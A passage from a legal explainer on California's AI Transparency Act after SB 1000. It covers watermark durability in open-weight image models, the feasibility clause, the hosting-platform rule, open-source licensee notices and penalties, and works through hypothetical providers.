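| Autoregressive, aggressive | 65% | 21 | 1 in 18 |

A verification tool could still make a fairly confident match after gentle fine-tuning of the diffusion model, because it only has to compare the picture with one known message. After aggressive fine-tuning, the same tool would wrongly flag 25,000 of every million unmarked pictures. A longer message would reduce these errors, but making it too long would harm the picture or the accuracy.

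*AquaLoRA* (2024) similarly found that fine-tuning a customised model gradually destroyed its mark, though it also significantly damaged the pictures. But combining the model with a popular add-on that speeds up generation raised the mark's bit accuracy to 97.04%.

*OpenMarkX* also reports results for text, which the Act doesn't require anyone to mark. Its detector, set to flag 5% of unmarked passages by mistake, recognised 70% of marked passages after 300 steps of fine-tuning, but only 37% after 1,500. The best competing methods recognised 48% and 23% respectively. *OpenStamp* (2026), which builds its mark into a language model's final layer, also reports better resistance to fine-tuning than earlier methods.

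Each method's designers reported these numbers, and their tests differ too much to rank the methods. The image results don't show how well trained-in marks would work for video or speech. But they make it hard to call any mark in a downloadable model "permanent", and doubtful that such a mark is even "extraordinarily difficult to remove".

A durable mark can also mislead. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes Fernhill's model and publishes the result. The hobbyist is now a covered provider of the new model, and its pictures must carry the hobbyist's name and the new system's name. If Fernhill's old mark survives, a verification tool may attribute the pictures to Fernhill. The surviving mark is most useful when the person who modifies the model doesn't publish it, because nobody else then has a duty to mark the output.

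### Does the Act excuse what open weights can't do?

Whether open-weight models can comply depends on how the feasibility clause that opens section 22757.3(a) fits with the criteria listed below it. One criterion is that the disclosure be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Morrison Foerster's summary repeats both provisions but doesn't cover what happens when they conflict.

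#### The lenient reading

On the lenient reading, the opening words qualify everything that follows, so a publisher only has to make the marks as complete and durable as the technology allows.

The grammar favours this reading because the feasibility clause comes before both the duty to include a disclosure and the list of criteria. "To the extent" also suggests a matter of degree, so a publisher who can meet only part of the requirement must still meet that part.

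The legislature used similar wording in AB 2713, another amendment to the Act that Governor Newsom signed on 30 September. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a large online platform must not, "to the extent technically feasible", knowingly strip provenance data. The phrase clearly limits the whole prohibition in that bill.

The findings at the start of SB 1000 support the same conclusion. They describe provenance technology as "still developing" and call for information that is "resilient to common transformations to the extent technically feasible". This wording limits durability to what is feasible, and it suggests that lawmakers were mainly thinking of everyday changes, such as compression, rather than a determined expert with a copy of the model.

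The June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also supports the lenient reading, at least on its ninth page. It lists among the bill's major changes that the "latent disclosure requirements apply only to the extent they are technically feasible", and those requirements include durability.

#### The strict reading

On the strict reading, the opening words concern only whether a provider can include a disclosure at all. If it can, the disclosure must meet every criterion, including durability.

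The best evidence is that SB 1000 removed the feasibility wording from the old criterion, which the California Legislature's 2025 digest describes as "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". SB 1000 also added "or tamper with". Courts often presume that legislators who change a law's wording mean to change its effect.

A second deletion is also a problem for small publishers. The old law required a disclosure to convey the required information only as far as was "technically feasible and reasonable". SB 1000 dropped "reasonable", which might have let publishers take cost into account.

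The June analysis also supports this reading on page 4, though it supports the other one on page 9. Page 4 describes the change as a clarification that disclosures need only include "specified information" to the extent technically feasible. That information includes the provider's name, the system and the time, but not durability, which is a separate criterion.

A prosecutor could add that durable marking is feasible, because the developer could keep the weights private and run the model as a service. On this view, the developer made compliance impossible by choosing to release the weights and can't use that choice as an excuse.

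#### Which reading is better?

The lenient reading is more convincing. A simple explanation for the deleted words is that the legislature had put a feasibility clause at the front of the section and didn't need another one further down. The two remarks in the June analysis are weak evidence for either reading, because the staff who wrote it probably didn't notice that the remarks differed.

The strict reading would also effectively ban people from publishing open-weight media models in California if nobody can make an extraordinarily durable mark for downloadable weights. None of the legislature's analyses mentions a ban. The Senate's analysis on CalMatters explains that deleting the threshold would impose disclosure duties on people who modify open-source systems, which assumes that those people can comply. The hosting rule would be a strange way to impose a ban, since it prohibits only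 systems that don't place disclosures.

The argument that developers should keep their weights private has a similar weakness. The Act doesn't prescribe how anyone must distribute a model, so a court would have to find a preference for private weights in the word "feasible".

A statement from Europe gives weaker support for the view that the Act doesn't ban open weights. In the August press release from Senator Josh Becker's office, the chairs of the European working group on marking described their rules as "aligned" with California's. Europe's duty expressly allows for technical limits and cost, so a Californian ban on open weights would have been a striking difference to overlook. But the chairs were describing the Act before SB 1000 changed it.

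Even under the lenient reading, a publisher who does nothing isn't excused, because adding a mark through code is clearly feasible and training one into an image model is becoming feasible. As the methods improve, a publisher whose model was marked as well as possible in 2026 may have to do more for the next release. It is unclear from the Act whether the publisher must also improve the old model.

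### What can a careful publisher do?

A careful publisher can combine several imperfect measures:

- **Make marking the default.** The publisher can release the weights together with working code that adds a watermark and a manifest, and use that code in every example. Free software reduces the work. *MarkDiffusion* (2025), for instance, is an open-source toolkit with eight watermarking methods for a common type of image model.
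- **Train a mark into the weights.** This covers people who use other software. It is most realistic for publishers who already have the skill and computing power to train a model.
- **Provide a detector.** The duty to offer a verification tool has no feasibility clause, so the publisher needs a tool that recognises whatever marks the model makes.
- **Keep records.** A dated note of the methods tried, the test results and the reasons for rejecting better-known alternatives would be useful evidence of what was feasible at the time.

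A provider may rely on a third party's detector only if people can reach it through the "user interface" of the provider's system. This is a problem for open-weight models, though not for services like Fernhill's, because a file of weights has no interface. A prominent link on the download page is the obvious substitute, but it doesn't quite match the statute's wording. The publisher could strengthen its position by also putting the link in the accompanying software, or by running its own detector, because the interface condition applies only to third-party tools.

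On the lenient reading, a publisher who takes all these steps has a good case. On the strict reading, the steps reduce the harm but don't make the publication lawful, so the only safe course would be to withhold the weights from Californians and perhaps offer a hosted demo, where the provider controls the output.

If a model were available only through a hosted demo, researchers couldn't inspect its weights and other developers couldn't adapt them. A volunteer would also have to pay for the computing that users now do on their own machines.

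### What is the hosting rule?

AB 853 added section 22757.3.2 to the Act in 2025. The section's only rule bars hosting platforms from knowingly offering a system "that does not place disclosures" under section 22757.3. Neither SB 1000 nor AB 2713 changed section 22757.3.2.

The rule gives the state a practical point of control because the thousands of people who publish modified models, many of them anonymous or abroad, are hard to find but tend to use a small number of sites. WITNESS complained in August that AB 853's platform-level protections don't reach a licensee who alters a system so that it no longer marks its output. That is true of the rules for social networks, but the hosting rule can reach such a licensee indirectly if the altered system appears on a site whose operator learns about it.

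Hugging Face and GitHub are the obvious examples of hosting platforms, but the definition has no minimum size and covers applications as well as websites. It therefore seems to include:

- a university's mirror of popular models;
- a desktop art program with a built-in menu for downloading models;
- a volunteer's personal page with one file on it.

The volunteer would be both a covered provider and a hosting platform. The word "knowingly" would offer little protection, because people generally know whether they have added marks to their own model. A volunteer who uploads the same file to Hugging Face is still a covered provider, but Hugging Face is the hosting platform.

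### How did deleting the threshold widen it?

SB 1000 expanded the hosting rule without changing a word of it. The effect comes from the way the Act's sections refer to one another:

1. The hosting rule applies to systems that don't place disclosures "pursuant to Section 22757.3".
2. Section 22757.3 requires disclosures only from covered providers.
3. Under the user threshold, smaller developers were not covered providers. Their models owed no disclosures, so a host could offer them unmarked.
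4. SB 1000 removed the threshold, which made those developers covered providers if their systems are publicly accessible in California.
5. Putting a model on a public download site makes it publicly accessible. The host's own page can therefore bring a model under the rule.

Suppose a site offers 100,000 image, video and audio models, of which 40 come from developers above the old threshold. Under the old definition, the host would have been responsible for those 40. It is now responsible for all 100,000, except any that are exempt. These figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible for a site where most contributors are individuals.

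The narrower rule never applied to anyone, because SB 1000 removed the threshold three months before the hosting rule was due to start.

The step-by-step reading makes more sense than a very literal one, under which the rule was always this broad and prohibited hosting any system "that does not place disclosures", whoever made it. On the literal reading, the reference to section 22757.3 would have little effect, and hosts would have had to remove small developers' models even though the Act did not require those developers to mark anything.

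In practice, the rule still does not reach some models, including text-only models and, until 2029, assistive technology. How it applies to add-on files is as unclear for hosts as it is for the files' authors, so a large site would have to decide how to treat them before it could count its affected models.

The two readings of the feasibility clause also apply to the hosting rule, which has no such clause of its own but refers to disclosures placed under a section that does. On the lenient reading, a host can offer a model whose publisher has done everything feasible, while on the strict reading it may have to remove nearly every open-weight media model it knows about.

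### What does "knowingly" require?

The Act doesn't define "knowingly". The clearest case is a host that leaves a model online despite having specific information about it, such as a model page that advertises "no watermark" or a convincing test report from a user. That host would struggle to deny that it knew.

The rule refers to making available "a GenAI system" that lacks disclosures, which suggests that a host has to know about the particular system. Hosts probably know in general that many models on their sites don't mark their output. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig found marks in only two of the ten Hugging Face models and demos in their 2025 study. If general knowledge were enough, "knowingly" would protect almost nobody.

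The hardest cases are those in which a host has only a hint that a model does not comply, such as a vague complaint or a form whose marking section the publisher left blank. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so a host that refuses to read complaints would be taking a risk. But a host is not deliberately ignorant merely because it does not investigate every model.

A prosecutor would have only a weak argument that hosts must investigate. The argument would be that SB 1000 provides that the Act's rules on licensees don't require providers to "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire" into what licensees do, while the hosting rule has no equivalent sentence. But the legislature wrote the hosting rule a year earlier, and a rule that applies only to knowing conduct doesn't normally need to add that ignorance is allowed.

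Checking a model is also difficult. The host would have to run it, generate some output and look for a mark that may be readable only with the publisher's detector. If the host finds no mark, the model may not have one, or the host may have used the wrong tool. The marking code may also be in a separate folder from the weights or on another site. The host then has to decide whether the "system" is the weights alone or the weights and the code.

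The rule gives hosts a reason not to test their models, because a host that tests may find that thousands of them don't comply and would then have to remove them. It therefore puts more pressure on conscientious hosts than on careless ones, unless courts are strict about deliberate ignorance.

### Mistakes in the definition

The hosting rule's definition contains several errors, which SB 1000 reprinted without correcting.

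The most obvious drafting error is in the definition, which omits "of" after "weights" in "the source code or model weights a generative artificial intelligence system", though no court would have trouble understanding the phrase.

The next phrase, "by a resident of the state", is more important. It most naturally describes who does the downloading, so the rule covers sites that let Californians download models. But the phrase follows the words for the AI system, so a host could argue that it describes who *made* the system. The rule would then cover a model from San Diego but not one from Seoul. This argument will probably fail, because that reading would defeat much of the rule's purpose and "download … by a resident" is better English than "system by a resident".

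Under its last clause, the definition applies regardless of whether "the terms of that use" include compensation, but nothing earlier in the definition refers to a use. The clause is probably meant to cover free downloads.

Finally, the Act defines a "GenAI hosting platform" but imposes the duty on a "GenAI *system* hosting platform". A host could argue that the Act never defines the platforms the duty covers. This is unpersuasive because the 2025 digest describes the duty as applying to "a GenAI system hosting platform, as defined", and the only available definition is that of "GenAI hosting platform".

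### How might hosts respond?

Neither Hugging Face nor GitHub appears to have announced how it will apply the rule. In June, GitHub published its coalition's objections to SB 1000, but its announcement concerned open-source licences and didn't mention the hosting rule. The omission is surprising because two of the coalition's four members run major hosting sites.

The coalition argued that terminating licences was unnecessary because developers who modify and deploy AI systems are "already directly covered by the law". For small developers, this is true only because SB 1000 removed the one-million-user threshold. The same change made hosts, including some of the coalition's members, responsible for small developers' models.

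The hosts have several options.

| Response | Main attraction | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Remove models after credible complaints | Fits a rule based on knowledge | People can file mistaken or malicious complaints |
| Ask publishers to attest that their models comply | Cheap, and gives the host evidence of good faith | Publishers may tick the box without understanding it |
| Filter uploads automatically | Works on a large scale | Can't reliably detect a trained-in mark |
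| Block downloads from California | Avoids most of the legal uncertainty | Cuts off Californian researchers, startups and hobbyists |

An attestation is a statement by the publisher, perhaps a box to tick when uploading a model. It would help with new uploads, but a host would have to decide what to do with old ones. Many authors no longer work on their models and won't answer an email. If the host removes every model without an attestation, useful work may disappear. If it leaves those models up, it may still be legally safe, since a missing attestation doesn't prove that the marks are missing.

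A filter could check each upload for marking code and flag models that lack it. It would wrongly flag some models that are trained to mark their output without separate code, and it might approve others whose marking code doesn't work. It would also have to distinguish models that generate media from those that only classify it. A cautious host could question the publishers of flagged models, but their answers might give the host the knowledge that triggers its duty.

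The bluntest option is to block users in California. A site that does this arguably no longer offers downloads to the state's residents, even if a few people get around the block. A big host would be turning away users in one of the world's main centres of AI development. A small university mirror or volunteer archive has less to lose and usually has no lawyer, so it is more likely to block the state or take down its media models.

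A large site would probably do best to ask for attestations on new uploads and investigate specific complaints about old ones. It could also list the type of mark, the required software and a link to the detector on each model's page. That would give users information they can't easily get now and let the host act on what it knows without testing its whole collection.

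## What must open-source developers do about other people's modified versions?

Like a hosting site, the original developer may learn that someone has stripped the marks from a model. The Act then gives the developer 72 hours to respond. Notifying the person responsible is enough, so the developer doesn't have to end anyone's licence. Developers must also tell licensees about their duties from the start, but they don't have to look for violations.

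Earlier versions of the clause required providers to end the licence, which open-source licences generally don't allow. This mattered little while the Act covered only systems with more than a million users. Without the threshold, the same duty would have applied to volunteers who publish image models.

### How the licensing clause changed

The wording of SB 942 below comes from AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act (2024)*, a database copy of the law. The June draft and the current law are on CalMatters.

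| | SB 942 | June 2026 draft | Current law |
|---|---|---|---|
| When granting a licence | Require by contract that the licensee keep the marking function | Make compliance a licence term, and reserve the right to end the licence | Notify the licensee of its duties |
| What triggers a response | Provider knows a licensee's changes stopped the system from marking content | Provider knows an identifiable licensee's changes made the system noncompliant | Same as the June draft |
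| Provider's response | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Terminate within 72 hours | Terminate or send a notice within 72 hours |
| Licensee's duty | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using or sharing it, including modified copies | After a notice, fix the system or stop using and sharing it, and report within 96 hours |
| Duty to monitor licensees | Not mentioned | None | None |

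Senator Becker's original version of SB 1000 would have cut the 96-hour deadline to 48 hours, but the June draft set it at 72. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the June wording would "ensure compatibility with common licensing practices". GitHub's coalition publicly disagreed a week after the committee's hearing.

The August amendments also deleted a clause that let government lawyers seek an injunction against a licensee who ignored a revocation. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* had pointed out that the June draft would have broken this clause by moving the licensing rules to a different subdivision without updating the cross-reference. The Act's general penalties apply to any "violator", which is broad enough to include licensees.

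### Can anyone end an open-source licence?

An open-source licence lets everyone use, study, change and share a piece of software. The permission has to last, because other people build on the software. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that the original developer generally can't withdraw the permission from people who already have a copy.

GitHub and its coalition partners argued that developers couldn't carry out a duty to revoke licenses. They warned that the duty would create uncertainty for everyone who builds on shared code, especially in community projects. They preferred the European approach of describing good practice in a model's documentation.

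On 3 July, Bradley Kühn (2026) replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* that the companies had wrongly described how these licences work.

#### Are the licences really irrevocable?

Kühn was right that "irrevocable" has exceptions. The GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known "copyleft" licence, ends automatically for anyone who breaks its terms. Copyleft licences require people who share modified versions to do so on the same terms. Some other licences end if the user starts certain kinds of lawsuit. In August, Michael Dolan's *For Approval* (2026) cited one that the Open Source Initiative, which reviews open-source licences, had approved.

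These exceptions would not have helped a provider who had to revoke a licence under SB 942. Someone who deletes a watermarking function from an open-source model has modified the software as the licence allows, without breaking the licence or suing anyone. A commenter replying to a post by the Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) concluded that a provider who ended the licence for this reason would itself be in breach.

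Kühn also welcomed the June draft's change from "revoke" to "terminate", because the GPL uses "terminate". But using the same word as the GPL doesn't give the provider grounds for termination.

#### Could developers add a term to the licence?

Kühn pointed out that permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, let distributors add their own conditions. He wrote that GitHub could release its whole Copilot assistant under the MIT licence with an extra term that satisfied the Act.

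This shows that a provider could obey the law, but not that the result would still be open source. The commenter argued that it wouldn't be, because the main definitions of free and open-source software both require freedom to modify it. That is the better view, because a licence that ends when someone removes a particular feature restricts modification.

However, SB 942 already required a contract term that preserved the marking function, so the problem was not new in the June draft, contrary to the commenter's account. The clause's history also doesn't support the commenter's claim that it was a deliberate attack on open-source licences. It began in a law for systems with over a million users, and the legislature softened it twice.

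For copyleft licences, Kühn relied on section 12 of GPLv3, which bars people from distributing the software if they can't satisfy both the licence and their other legal obligations. That is little help to a developer who wants to publish an open model. The section might not even apply, because a company that had stripped out the marks could satisfy both the GPL and the Act by putting them back.

As a fallback, Kühn suggested adding a term under section 7 of the same licence. But section 7 allows only a short list of extra restrictions and lets recipients remove any others. A duty to keep the marking software working isn't obviously on the list.

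#### Are these systems open source at all?

Kühn considered the dispute moot because the AI systems in wide use run trade-secret software on companies' servers. He noted that GitHub had not named any system that the law would obstruct. The template letter in Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026) makes a narrower claim, that none of the coalition's companies releases an "end-to-end" generative AI system under an open-source licence.

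The argument works for a commercial chatbot but not for the small publishers that SB 1000 brought under the Act. Even if a model does not meet a strict definition of open source, the licence on its weights can be irrevocable. The lack of examples is also weak evidence, because in June the revocation duty had not yet taken effect and was due to apply only above the user threshold.

#### Was termination necessary?

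WITNESS found Kühn's analysis persuasive and asked Becker on 17 August to keep the termination rule "as drafted". It argued that once a licensee removes the marks, ending the licence is "the only tool available" to stop the licensee from operating an unmarked system indefinitely.

That was too strong for a bill without a user threshold. A company that publishes a modified image model is probably a covered provider, so the state can act against it directly, as GitHub's coalition pointed out. WITNESS's argument was stronger for a company that keeps its modified copy private and publishes only the pictures, because that company probably isn't a covered provider. Even then, terminating the license works only if the licensee obeys or the provider sues, and few volunteers can afford a lawsuit.

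Four days after WITNESS's letter, the legislature made termination optional.

### The current rule, step by step

1. **On granting a licence,** the provider notifies the licensee of its obligations under the Act.
2. **On discovery,** a 72-hour clock starts. The provider must know that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies with the Act.
3. **Within 72 hours,** the provider either terminates the licensee's permission or sends a notice. The notice must identify the noncompliance and warn that the provider has to report the licensee to the Attorney General if the licensee doesn't resolve it.
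4. **Within 96 hours of receiving the notice,** the licensee must report to the provider that it has fixed the system or has stopped using it and making it available.
5. **If no report arrives,** or the report shows that the licensee did neither, the provider reports the licensee to the Attorney General.

If the provider uses its full 72 hours and the licensee receives the notice immediately, the licensee's deadline falls one week after the discovery. The Act sets no deadline for the provider's report to the Attorney General.

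The June draft expressly required a licensee to stop after termination, but the enacted text requires only a licensee who "receives a notice" to fix the system or stop. A provider who terminates without sending a notice has to rely on the licence and copyright law. A notice creates a legal duty for the licensee even if the licence is irrevocable, so it is the obvious choice for an open-source developer.

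Since the provider has no duty to monitor licensees, it doesn't have to test a licensee's repair. If the licensee falsely reports that it has restored the marks, the provider doesn't have to do anything more unless it learns that the report is false.

TechNet had asked that licensees have direct duties so that model developers wouldn't have to police them. Licensees now have such duties, but the developer still has to send the notice and, if necessary, report the licensee to the state.

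### Does a public licence create a "licensee"?

A company that negotiates a contract with a model's developer is clearly a licensee, but it is less clear that the word covers someone who downloads a model under a licence offered to everyone.

In discussing the June draft, *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* argues that a developer who publishes weights under a permissive licence has "no licensees in the relevant sense". On that view, the clause hardly affects such developers.

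But the Act's wording suggests that the clause also covers public licences. It applies when a provider "licenses its GenAI system to a third party", and a public licence does that for everyone who accepts it. The clause is also limited to "identifiable" licensees. A company already knows who signed its negotiated contracts, so the limit makes more sense if legislators expected some licensees to be anonymous downloaders. An open-source developer should assume that the clause applies.

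Some cases remain difficult:

- **Copies from other sites.** The GPL gives each recipient a licence directly from the original developer, even if the recipient got the software from someone else. A developer may therefore have licensees who have never visited the project's own page.
- **No licence at all.** A developer who gives up all rights in a model could argue that nobody needs a licence, so there are no licensees. The developer's own duty to mark the model's output would remain.
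- **Weights without copyright.** It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, people may be free to use the weights without accepting the licence, and a court would have to decide whether they are still licensees.

### Is a notice file enough?

Developers can probably comply by including a text file with the model's weights to explain licensees' duties. The Act requires the provider to "notify the licensee" when it provides the licence, but doesn't prescribe a form for the notice or require the licensee to acknowledge it. The legislature also replaced the compulsory licence terms with this duty two months after GitHub's coalition asked it to accept notices in documentation.

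A prosecutor could object that a notice in a file doesn't notify anyone if nobody opens the file. The developer can reduce this risk by also putting the notice on the download page. The file is still worth including because software often downloads models automatically, so the user may never see the page.

The notice should explain what a licensee must do after receiving a notice of noncompliance, including the 96-hour limit. It should also warn that anyone who publishes a modified version may have to mark its output and offer a verification tool. The developer should present this as information about the law and leave the licence unchanged, because a new licence condition might restrict people's right to modify the software, which an informational notice doesn't do.

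The duty applies when the developer licenses the model, so the developer doesn't have to trace everyone who downloaded it before 30 September 2026. Someone who downloads it from the same page today receives a new licence and should get the notice.

The duty, read literally, also applies to text-only models. Licensees of these models usually have nothing to mark, but a licensee who adds speech or image generation might, so a short notice is a sensible precaution.

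### A maintainer receives a complaint

Dana, a hypothetical volunteer, maintains Larkspur, an image model released under the MIT licence. Californians can download it, and its code adds a watermark and a signed manifest to its images. Dana includes a notice of licensees' duties in the download.

On Monday 11 January 2027, a stranger files an issue (a public problem report) on Larkspur's project page, alleging that a company called Brightlane offers a modified version of Larkspur that doesn't mark its pictures. The issue links to Brightlane's published code.

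| Time | What happens | Effect under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Dana reads the issue, follows the link and sees that Brightlane deleted the marking code | Dana's 72 hours start |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Dana emails a notice, which Brightlane receives at once | Brightlane's 96 hours start |
| Friday, 9 a.m. | Dana's deadline passes | Dana has already complied |
| Monday 18 January, 9 a.m. | Brightlane's deadline passes | Brightlane must have reported that it fixed the model or stopped |

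Brightlane's four days include a weekend and end on a public holiday. The Act counts hours and makes no exception for either.

If Brightlane replies that it has restored the watermark and manifest, Dana can close the issue. If it refuses or doesn't answer, Dana must report Brightlane to the Attorney General, who has to set up a way to receive such reports. Dana doesn't have to go to court or persuade Brightlane to restore them.

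#### What if the facts are less clear?

Dana's clock started on Tuesday because Dana discovered the problem then. If Dana had ignored the project for a month, the issue alone would not have started the clock. In a project with several maintainers, the Act doesn't settle whether one volunteer's discovery counts as knowledge by the whole project.

If the issue contained an accusation against Brightlane but no evidence, Dana would have only an allegation, not knowledge. The Act expressly excuses providers from having to "investigate, or otherwise inquire", so Dana would not have to look into it. If the evidence were strong but incomplete, Dana could easily email an early notice, which would avoid an argument about when Dana knew.

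The complaint might name only an online account, such as "pixelfan88". The Act doesn't define "identifiable", so it is unclear whether Dana must know who the person is or only how to contact them. If the site lets Dana message the account, it would be prudent to send the notice that way.

Brightlane might also reply that Dana is mistaken, because Brightlane replaced Larkspur's watermark with its own. Brightlane would then not be saying that it had repaired its version or stopped using it, so on a literal reading Dana would have to report Brightlane to the Attorney General. A court would probably decide that no report was due if Brightlane's version had complied all along. The Act has no procedure for contesting a notice, so Dana might reasonably send the report and include Brightlane's explanation.

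Suppose hundreds of people have already downloaded Brightlane's unmarked version and run it without changing anything. Dana has no duty to pursue them, because the clause applies only to a licensee who "modified" the system. Brightlane's deadline doesn't bind these users either. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* criticised the June draft for assuming that a provider could stop people further down a chain of recipients from sharing a model. The enacted rule drops that assumption, but it leaves the unmarked copies in circulation.

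### What conflict with open licences remains?

The Act's direct legal conflict with standard open-source licences is largely gone. Developers can keep using these licences because the Act no longer requires them to add conditions to a licence or end it.

Brightlane's licence still permits it to remove the marks, while the Act may require it to put them back. Both can be true because a licence only gives the developer's permission and doesn't excuse anyone from obeying other laws. But such a requirement limits the freedom to modify software, which open-source developers value. The limit may even apply abroad. If a French company removes the marks from a version that it offers only in France, it is unclear whether that version "no longer complies" with a Californian law that might not apply to it.

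Volunteers may also have to report members of their own community to the state, sometimes over an honest mistake. Some companies may respond by hiding which models they use, which would make violations harder to find. GitHub's coalition won its main point about revocation, but didn't get the rule it had asked for, which developers could have satisfied with documentation alone.

The legislature considered a simpler solution this year for a different law, the state's rules on checking users' ages. Slater says legislators revised those rules so that "operating system provider" excludes those who distribute software under licences that let people copy, share and modify it. A similar exemption from SB 1000's licensing clause would have spared volunteers this work, but it would also have let a developer ignore clear evidence that a company had removed the marks.

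Slater argues that a developer's obligations should depend on what the developer knows and controls. Under the enacted clause, Dana has to act only on knowledge, which fits that principle. The clause follows the principle less closely on control, because Dana has to send the notice, wait for an answer and report Brightlane if none comes, even though Dana can't control what the company does with its copy.

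## What happens to a provider that does not comply?

A covered provider that breaks the Act owes $5,000 per violation, and each day of noncompliance counts as a new violation. Only government lawyers can sue for the penalty. As of early December 2026, the Attorney General does not appear to have brought a case under the Act, issued guidance on it or opened a channel for reporting licensees. The risk of a lawsuit therefore looks low for most small providers, but the penalty could bankrupt one that loses.

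### The penalties

Section 22757.4 sets the ordinary penalty. Section 22757.4.1 sets a much higher one for falsely presenting a system as primarily assistive technology, since systems that are primarily assistive technology are exempt from the Act until 2029. The table is based on the chaptered text on CalMatters.

| Violator | Penalty per violation | Does each day count separately? |
|---|---|---|
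| Covered provider | $5,000 | Yes |
| Large online platform | $5,000 | Yes |
| Maker of cameras, phones or voice recorders | $5,000 | Yes |
| GenAI hosting platform | $5,000 | Not stated |
| Licensee that ignores a notice | $5,000 | Not stated, unless it is also a covered provider |
| Covered provider that falsely claims assistive status | $50,000 | Yes |

AB 853 left hosting platforms out of the rule that makes each day a separate violation. A California Legislature analysis of SB 1000 describes the daily rule without mentioning this exception, but a court would follow the statute's list of who the rule covers. A host that knowingly offers one unmarked model for a year might therefore owe $5,000, while the model's author would owe about $1.8 million. The host would owe more if a court counted each download as a violation.

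The $5,000 penalty is fixed, whereas California's general law against unfair business practices lets a judge choose any amount up to $2,500 per violation. The penalty also doesn't depend on a provider's size, income or intentions. Thirty days of noncompliance costs $150,000, which is $750 per user for a demo with 200 users and 15 cents per user for a service with a million.

The constitutional bans on excessive fines give small defendants some protection. In a 2005 tobacco case, the California Supreme Court included the defendant's ability to pay among the factors courts should weigh. A volunteer might well get the penalty reduced on this ground, but only after defending a lawsuit.

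Falsely claiming assistive status for a system can cost its provider more than $50,000 a day. Such a system is not exempt, so its provider also owes the ordinary $5,000 a day if the system lacks the required marks.

The section on false claims has two drafting problems. Its daily rule refers to a provider "in violation of this section", although the prohibition is elsewhere and the section contains only penalties. A court would probably overlook this. The second problem is harder to fix. The $50,000 penalty expires on 1 January 2029, but the prohibition and the sentence excluding false claims from the ordinary penalty do not. From 2029, a false claim in an advertisement would still be illegal but would carry no penalty under the Act. A false statement in the mark itself might still cost the provider $5,000 a day, because marks will then have to indicate whether the system is assistive.

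### How would a court count Fernhill's violations?

Suppose Fernhill, the hypothetical startup with 20,000 monthly users, goes 30 days without offering a verification tool or marking the 400,000 pictures its users make in that time. The total penalty would depend on what counts as one violation.

| Method of counting | Violations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One for each day | 30 | $150,000 |
| One for each day and each of the two duties | 60 | $300,000 |
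| One for each unmarked picture | 400,000 | $2 billion |

The first method fits the text best, because the Act treats each day in violation of "this chapter" as one violation, however many of the chapter's duties the provider has broken. Even under this method, two days of penalties would exceed the low estimate of Fernhill's first-year compliance costs, and 11 days would exceed the high estimate.

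Each unmarked image is arguably a separate violation, because the Act requires a disclosure in "any" image the system creates. The daily clause doesn't expressly limit violations to one per day. California courts have also counted individual misleading communications as separate violations under other consumer laws.

But if every picture counted as a separate violation, the daily clause would add almost nothing to the marking duty, and a three-person company could owe $2 billion for a month's illustrations. Violations would be impossible to count for a downloadable model, because its publisher can't know how many pictures other people make with it. A court is unlikely to accept this method, but government lawyers could still threaten to use it to push a provider into settling.

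Section 340 of California's Code of Civil Procedure generally allows one year to sue for a penalty owed to the state. If that limit applies, a continuing violation counted by the day would cost a provider at most about $1.8 million, however long it lasted.

### Who can sue?

The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. California has 58 counties and more than 480 cities, so there are hundreds of potential plaintiffs. Few of their legal offices have staff who work on AI, though San Francisco's city attorney sued AI nudification sites in 2024. The Act does not authorize district attorneys to sue, although they bring many of the state's consumer cases.

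A plaintiff that wins also recovers its reasonable legal fees, but the Act doesn't give a winning provider the same right.

Private individuals can't sue for the penalty. They might sue under the law against unfair business practices, which lets people who have lost money through an unlawful practice ask for an injunction or their money back. But most of them would struggle to show that a missing mark cost them money.

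### No time to prepare

Newly covered providers had no grace period after 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster alerted businesses the next day that they might already have new duties. A provider that had done nothing by 5 December had been in violation for 67 days, which comes to $335,000 in penalties at $5,000 a day.

The largest providers had almost two years to prepare between the signing of SB 942 and the date its duties began. Licensees who receive a notice get 96 hours to fix a modified system, but a covered provider gets no such period for its own system, and a plaintiff can sue it without warning.

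The feasibility clause might help a little in the first days, since adding a reliable watermark takes time. It would be a weak excuse by December, and it wouldn't cover a missing verification tool. Government lawyers may choose not to pursue a provider that was working in good faith to comply, but they don't have to be lenient.

### The end of some earlier lawsuits

Providers with more than a million users could have faced lawsuits from 2 August. SB 1000 ends any suit filed before it took effect if the conduct is no longer a violation. For example, a city could continue a September lawsuit against an image generator's provider over missing latent disclosures, but not one for failing to offer visible labels, because SB 1000 abolished that duty.

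The clause mentions only suits filed before 30 September, so read literally, it would not stop a city from suing in November over a visible label missing in August. A court would probably find it strange to dismiss the earlier suit and allow the later one. The question may never arise, as there is no sign that anyone sued during those 59 days.

### Enforcement so far

SB 1000 requires the Attorney General to set up a system for providers to report licensees, but gives no deadline. Until that system exists, a developer such as Dana, whose licensee ignores a notice, could report the licensee to the Attorney General by letter or email and keep a copy.

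The office has been active on AI in other ways. On the day Newsom signed SB 1000, Rob Bonta announced a subpoena to OpenAI in the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. He sued the company in November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

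These cases suggest that the office is focusing on large companies and serious incidents. The legislature's fiscal analysis projected only minor enforcement costs, which would probably not cover a campaign against hobbyists. The state is very unlikely to contact a volunteer who offers a harmless image model.

The risk is higher for a service that makes realistic faces or voices, especially if someone has used it for fraud or sexual abuse. Government lawyers could add a claim under the Act to a larger case with little extra work. They could test a service by making a picture on its website and looking for the mark. If they can't find a tool for reading the mark, that is evidence of another violation.

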